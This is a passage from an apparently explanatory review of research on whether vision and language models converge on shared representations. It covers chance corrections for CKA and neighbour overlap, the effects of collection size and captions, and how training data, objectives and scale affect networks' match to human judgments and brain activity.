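With 1,024 items, the similarity expected by chance is 0.16 for random vectors of 192 numbers and 0.89 for random vectors of 8,192. Real representations are less spread out than random vectors, so their chance level is lower, but it can still rise with width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

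Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score for the correctly paired pictures and captions, including the choice of the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, and repeat the whole calculation.
3. Do this many times, and find the threshold c that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the original score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with zero if s is below c.

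The correction leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets a score no better than chance to 0. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, the version defined above, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The correction barely affects neighbour overlap because the overlap expected by chance depends on k and the number of items, not on the model's width.

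They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships (which items are near which). After correction, they found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. If one model places three items at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at 2, 5 and 9, the models agree on which is nearest but not on how near it is.

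Two models that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. Huh and colleagues' argument about an idealised world predicts equal distances, which is more than the Aristotelian hypothesis claims. But a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and a lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't show that models differ globally.

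### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend. When researchers choose the best layers, the threshold c is close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if the models match best at a different pair.

Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.40 and 0.30. The corrected scores are

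(0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22 and (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.14

The correction reverses the ranking, so the larger model now scores lower than the smaller one. To test whether such reversals happen in practice, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families of models.

| Language models | Size trend before correction | Size trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
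| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the uncorrected score. In Pythia, it grew more slowly, and the trend remained after correction. When the researchers chose a middle or final layer of each model in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

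Their explanation is incomplete, though. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to persist if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed again. They also had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend statistically.

The evidence for convergence, including local convergence, can depend on how researchers prepare the activations, even without a search over layers. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the size trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, a measure of local similarity.

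### Shared relationships or shared distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length of links. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

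After the shuffling correction, this share was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances too. They gave each shared link or shared neighbour a weight of

w = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models, put on a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these three tolerances, neighbour overlap kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value on average, and tree overlap kept 83, 35 and 6 per cent.

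Requiring stricter agreement must lower the scores, so the change in the size trend is more informative. The size trend weakened at both the local and the global scale as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the minimum spanning tree is a good measure of global structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping in that link would make the tree shorter. In their tests, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two models' trees shared. The other shared links were usually more common than expected by chance, but showed no clear trend with model size. Most of the apparent global convergence may therefore be local convergence measured in another way.

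Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with enough data, two common training objectives lead to the same ordering of all distances but to different distances. If this were the main difference between real vision and language models, a curve that stretches distances without reordering them would convert one model's distances into the other's. But when they fitted such curves to 136 pairs of real models, the fit was hardly better than with a straight line, so real models also order many distances differently.

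### Larger collections of pictures

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are roughly the closest 1 per cent. In a collection this small, two models may share a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026).

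The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items, or from an average of 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten to 0.08. The lower overlap is still thousands of times the chance level, but very far from a shared representation. For pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

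When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of items in every collection, the overlap between the vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model group items into similar broad categories but organise the details differently. For a photograph of a car, the nearest item in a vision model might be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make.

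Shi and colleagues reply that the overlap falls at least partly because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues make much the same point, but they base their conclusion on the overlap falling less between models of the same kind. Shi and colleagues also found this difference. Each time the collection doubled, the overlap fell by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14 per cent between vision models, and by less than 1 per cent between copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

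Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and calculated the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances. Longer descriptions increased the similarity between vision and language models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The correlation between a vision model and a language model reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the correlation between two vision models.

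Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, it reached 77 to 85 per cent of the corresponding level. This fits poorly with their view that the models disagree most about fine detail, so the models may also disagree about how whole categories relate to one another.

Their results also expose a weakness in the measure, because low overlap can reflect the make-up of the collection as well as a difference between the models. When they added several pictures for each caption, or several captions for each picture, the overlap fell, even when they counted any picture or caption of the right item as a match. If the collection has several pictures of each scene, a photograph's nearest neighbours may all show the same scene, while its caption's nearest neighbours still describe other scenes.

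### Recent models and better captions

If convergence continues, today's stronger language models should be more similar to vision models than the models of 2024 were. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images. When they measured capability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the recent models did not follow the earlier trend. Extrapolating that trend predicted the recent models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than using their average similarity for every model.

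*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. Across 21 language models, neighbour overlap with DINOv3 on the Wikipedia images had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another language model shortened those captions to about a tenth of their length, so clarity and relevance seem to matter more than length.

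The trend also depends on the ability tested. On DOCCI, language models' similarity to DINOv3 correlated strongly with their scores on science questions but not significantly with their scores on mathematical word problems. Answering science questions, like recognising objects, draws on knowledge of ordinary things, whereas arithmetic has less to do with what a photograph shows.

The scores below all use ten neighbours. The first two rows come from Koepke and colleagues, and the others from Herbst and colleagues.

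| Models compared | Items searched | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and a language model | 15 million web images and captions | 0.008 |
| DINOv2 and a language model | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.135 |
| DINOv3 and a language model | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.143 |
| Vision and language models | 1,024 with better captions | above 0.3 |
| Two vision models | 1,024 from Wikipedia | up to 0.54 |
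| Two language models | 1,024 from Wikipedia | about 0.5 |

Better captions double the similarity score, but it is still well below the score for two models of the same kind. The shared structure also takes up little of each representation. Herbst and colleagues compressed the language models' vectors, which had between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers, to about 100 numbers and kept most of the similarity.

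A score of 0.3 is more impressive when compared with CLIP's. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained together to match photographs with their captions, yet the pair scored lower than some vision and language models trained separately. CLIP is still useful for finding the photograph that fits a caption, so two representations can correspond well in practice without sharing many neighbours.

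### What similarity would prove

Similar representations can still represent the world incorrectly. Two networks that both learned to tell dogs from hens by the background, as in the earlier example, would have a perfect similarity score. Shared errors can raise similarity in real models too, as with the scientific models tested on unfamiliar molecules.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this difficulty to an older problem in philosophy. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The pattern might mean "dog", in which case the response to the horse is a mistake, or "dog or badly lit horse", in which case it isn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlations between the pattern and its causes can't show which meaning is right, because the pattern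 correlates with both.

Many philosophers answer that the pattern's meaning depends on its function. If an animal's brain uses the pattern to respond to dogs, and evolved or learned to do so because those responses succeeded, using it to respond to a horse is an error. Neighbour overlap and CKA measure how a model arranges its items, but not how the rest of the model uses that arrangement. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for convergence may show only that large training sets lead different models to organise information in similar, useful ways.

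This is a strong objection to the claim that similarity alone reveals reality. It is weaker against the modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models share a statistical summary of their observations. But that version still needs evidence that the similarity comes from the world rather than from something else the models have in common.

Vision and language models may agree partly because their training data are similar. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising, given how much the models' internet data overlap. Photographs and captions also reflect what people choose to photograph and write about, so two models could agree because both learned human interests. All these comparisons used existing models, so the researchers could not control how much their training data had in common.

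Shared architecture may also cause the similarity. The vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared with each other were all transformers. Among the scientific models, those with the same architecture were the most similar on unfamiliar molecules, so a shared architecture can make models similar on inputs unlike their training data.

Huh and colleagues get better evidence from an experiment on colour, because it includes an independent standard. They made one map of colours from how often colours occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models trained on text. Both kinds of map roughly matched the standard, CIELAB, a colour scale designed so that equal steps look equally large to people. But CIELAB describes human colour vision, not the physics of light, so we would also expect this result if photographs and text both reflect how people see.

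Researchers can also test whether one model can use another's representation. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear layer. The combined system described pictures and answered questions about them well. This comes closer to the test of function that Landau and Keren want, since the language model has to use the vision model's representation to perform a task. However, the linear layer can rotate and stretch that representation, so the system can succeed even if the two models' representations differ in the distances between inputs, or even in which inputs are neighbours.

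A stronger test would use a system with known rules, such as a simulated world, and train one model only on pictures of it and another only on measurements. Researchers could keep the two sets of training examples separate and use different architectures. If the models became more similar to each other and closer to the known rules as they grew, shared data and shared design would be much less plausible explanations for the similarity.

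## How training data and objectives change image representations

Researchers can separate the effects of data and architecture more easily when they study only image models. They can keep the architecture fixed and change the training photographs, or keep both fixed and change the objective, the quantity that training minimises.

### What each training task lets a network discard

Four kinds of training task are common. In training with labels, the network learns to name the main object in each photograph. In contrastive training, it is given an altered copy of a photograph, such as a cropped or recoloured one, and has to pick out another copy of the same photograph from copies of different ones. In training with captions, it matches photographs to their descriptions, as CLIP does. In masked training, it fills in the missing pixels of pictures that have been partly hidden.

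| Training task | Differences the network has to keep | Differences it can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Between categories | Within a category |
| Contrastive pairs | Between one photograph and another | Whatever the alterations change |
| Captions | Those that captions mention | Those that captions leave out |
| Masked pixels | Those that help to predict the hidden pixels, such as colour and texture | Those that don't help |

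In contrastive training, the usual loss for each copy is

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two matching copies, each s⁻ is the similarity to a copy of a different photograph, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. A photograph of a red tomato is (1, 1), a copy tinted green is (1, −1), and a red car is (−1, 1). The tomato's similarity to both its copy and the car is 0, so similarity doesn't distinguish the copy from the car. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.69. If the network drops the colour number, the similarities become 1 and −1, and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes the network to discard colour, which it would need to tell a ripe tomato from a green one.

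Engineers recolour the copies because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a network could otherwise match them by colour without recognising anything. Recolouring usually removes only part of the network's information about colour. Engineers apply the loss to a few extra layers, which they remove after training, and the remaining layers can still hold some of that information.

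Training on labels determines less about a representation than the table suggests, because a network can keep differences it doesn't need to predict the labels. According to *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, training on object identity doesn't determine whether a network discards other information about a scene, keeps it separate from identity or entangles the two. In monkeys, higher visual areas keep an object's pose and background more separate from its identity than lower areas do, which makes the identity easier to read. A network that only names objects could discard pose, but an animal also needs it to grasp them.

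The training photographs also limit what a network can learn from any of these tasks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained on ImageNet that developed very few units that respond specifically to bodies, although human visual cortex has large areas devoted to them. The researchers suspect that ImageNet contains too little variety in body poses and social interactions.

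### Objective, architecture and size compared

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) examines which of these choices matters most. It compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, from everyday photographs to medical images, to test whether two models that represent images similarly on one dataset also do so on another.

For each collection, they calculated the similarity of all 2,016 pairs of models, mainly with linear CKA. They then correlated the scores between collections. For example, if three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on dogs and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on flowers, the correlation is 1. The models are less alike on flowers, but the same pairs are still the most and least similar.

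The average correlation between collections was 0.76, and the training objective affected it most. Scores were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. They were least consistent when one model had learned from captions and the other from labels. Convolutional networks and transformers showed no significant difference, though pairs that mixed the two were slightly less consistent. Size had a smaller effect than the objective.

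This measures how stable similarity is, not how high it is. On individual collections, models trained with captions were the most similar to one another, regardless of architecture.

The comparison can't fully separate the effects of the objective from those of the data, because only caption-trained models used the very largest datasets and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k used labels. The amount of data seemed to matter little, but all 64 models were trained on large, varied datasets. When Ciernik and colleagues tested models trained on less varied images, consistency changed noticeably.

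Ciernik and colleagues also tested Huh and colleagues' claim that better models have more similar representations. On image collections from a single domain, such as flowers, the models that did well nearly always had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual clues, so several strategies can succeed. If so, making a test more varied doesn't always reduce the number of representations that do well on it.

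### Judgments of similarity by people

An earlier paper, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), compared networks with people using 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people, who saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. Almost everyone picks the candelabra when the other pictures are a cat and a dog, but people disagree when the others are a knife and a table. Because of such disagreements, no model could match more than about 67 per cent of the answers. Guessing would match 33 per cent.

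In the odd-one-out task, a network is shown three pictures, and its choice is the one left over after pairing the two whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity. Across many models available in 2022, accuracy at this task had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on ImageNet. Odd-one-out accuracy differed substantially among ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives, but was about the same among networks of different designs trained with the same objective. Adding parameters made no consistent difference.

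The training data mattered too. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to each network's vectors to bring them closer to people's judgments, then tested it on new pictures. The networks trained on captions and a transformer trained on about 3 billion labelled photographs scored 60 to 61.5 per cent, better than those trained on ImageNet. This suggests that the larger and more varied data helped more than the captions did. However, the caption-trained models scored about the same as each other, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data of this kind would probably not close the remaining gap.

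The networks also matched people better on some subjects than on others. Even ImageNet networks captured the similarities among foods or animals fairly well, but they did poorly on objects connected with sport or royalty. People group a crown with a throne because they know about kings, but that connection does little to help a network that learns only to name objects.

The odd-one-out task favours representations that separate broad categories. A later paper by the same group, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), points out that three randomly chosen pictures usually differ in broad category, so people's answers contain little information about fine detail. A network could therefore do well on the task without being able to tell dog breeds apart.

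### Predicting activity in the brain

Other researchers compare networks with brains by showing the same pictures to a network and to a monkey or a person, and recording activity in the visual areas of the brain. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the recordings from the network's activations, and test it on pictures they didn't use for fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, usually adjusted for noise in the recordings.

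According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), a large 2024 comparison by Conwell and colleagues found that very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and that the variety of images a network was trained on (its "visual diet") had the most consistent effect on the match.

Conwell and colleagues used existing networks, many of which differed in several ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 of their own for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They varied the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training photographs, and compared the results with recordings from four visual areas in monkeys.

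Architecture mattered most when there were few training photographs. Some convolutional networks predicted neural responses fairly well even with random weights. Transformers started far behind but approached the same level as the data grew. The objective affected learning speed more than the final match to the brain. A small transformer needed many more training steps with labels than with self-supervised objectives to reach the same match, while a ResNet-50 learned at a similar pace with either.

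The choice of training images had a more lasting effect. Networks trained on images of places matched the brain less well than expected from the trend for general photographs, and training on handwritten digits brought almost no improvement. Most of any increase in compute was best used for more data. With ten times the compute, a network should get about five times as many training examples but only twice as many parameters.

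In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite pictures or 10 million microscope pictures of cells. The type of picture affected how closely the network matched human brain activity, and the highest scores in the study came from large networks trained on the largest number of everyday photographs. People grow up seeing rooms and faces rather than cell nuclei, so a network trained on similar images has an advantage on this test.

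### Whether better networks are closer to biological vision

For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed. For the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, the best predictions improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. At that point, the predictions explained about half of the variation in neural activity, and they got worse as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy on a version of ImageNet, predicted the activity of these neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

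A second set of recordings from monkeys showed the same reversal, as did a test of which parts of a picture matter for recognition. People highlighted the regions that helped them recognise an object, and Linsley and colleagues compared these with the regions that influenced each network's answer. The most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks, which can be shortcuts but do raise accuracy on ImageNet.

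When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the same image regions as people, the networks also became better at predicting neurons' responses. The limit on these predictions therefore seems to come more from the training objective than from the architecture.

Gokce and Schrimpf found levelling off rather than decline, and only for neurons. They also measured how closely each network's mistakes matched those of primates, and that score kept rising. Their fitted curves are

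match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

where C is training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. The curves give the following scores:

| Training compute (operations) | Match to behaviour | Match to neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The first thousandfold increase in compute improves both behavioral and neural alignment scores, but the second adds 0.21 to the behavioral score and only 0.04 to the neural score. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that these trends may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Still, two systems can make increasingly similar mistakes while their internal representations become only slightly more alike.

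Raugel and colleagues found that, among four versions of DINOv3 trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs, the average correlation with human brain activity rose with every increase in size, from 0.096 to 0.107. But the largest version had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, so this 11 per cent improvement also looks like levelling off. The gains from size were greatest in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and small in the first visual areas. Linsley and colleagues' recordings covered only one part of the visual system, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

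*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. The researchers reused the earlier set of more than 600 networks, added larger ones from other laboratories, and tested them all on eight collections of recordings from monkeys and people. In every collection, scores rose with compute and data and then levelled off. More accurate networks had higher average scores. The gains shrank among the most accurate networks, but scores did not generally decline.

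They also found that part of the apparent ceiling comes from the test. Fitting the linear formula to more recordings raised the scores more than any change to the networks did. On four of the eight collections, the trend suggested that enough recordings would produce a perfect score. A low score can therefore mean either that the network lacks the correspondence or that researchers have too little brain data to find it.

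### How much a good match proves

The test can also be too easy. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with the brain activity of ten people watching short videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, came first, closely followed by two versions of CLIP (one convolutional, one a transformer) and a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. In most brain regions, the linear formula predicted a person's activity from the best models at least as well as from another person's brain, so the test could no longer rank these models.

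A stricter test has been proposed for whether a model resembles a brain region. A region of one person's brain predicts some regions of another person's brain well and others badly, and this profile is very stable from person to person. A model that truly resembles the region should have the same profile. Suppose a region predicts three areas of another brain with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A model that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 on those areas matches the region's score on the first but has the wrong profile. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models that had tied on the ordinary test differed sharply on this one.

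Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for the ties. They searched for activation directions shared by networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The shared directions also best matched the human brain. Reducing a network's activations to fewer than ten of these directions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

This is some of the best evidence that different systems learn something in common from natural images. But ten numbers are far too few to contain everything a network represents about an image. *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features, such as simple or common ones, much more strongly than others, and that these can dominate comparisons with brains. The score may hardly change because it mostly reflects a few strong features, while the networks and the brain differ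 in many weaker ones.

Studies of language models and brains have run into similar problems. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. Several studies found that larger language models predict brain activity better, but when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the linear formula that predicts brain activity more numbers to use, whatever the model has learned. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. These results are more consistent with the match levelling off than with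 steady convergence.

### Broad in relation to a purpose

Improving a network for one purpose can make it worse for another. When Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf continued training a small transformer on both ImageNet and brain recordings, its average match to the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Four other networks showed the same trade-off.

Which training data makes a network most like primates can depend on how likeness is measured. EcoSet is a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, networks trained on EcoSet levelled off at a slightly higher match to neurons than ImageNet networks did (0.48 versus 0.46). But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that EcoSet networks agreed less well than ImageNet networks with people's judgments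 of similarity.

A representation can be close to optimal for its training task and poor for another. For example, ten million satellite pictures are a broad training set for mapping forests but a narrow one for predicting how people see faces. An engineer can judge whether a training task is broad enough only after deciding what the network is for.
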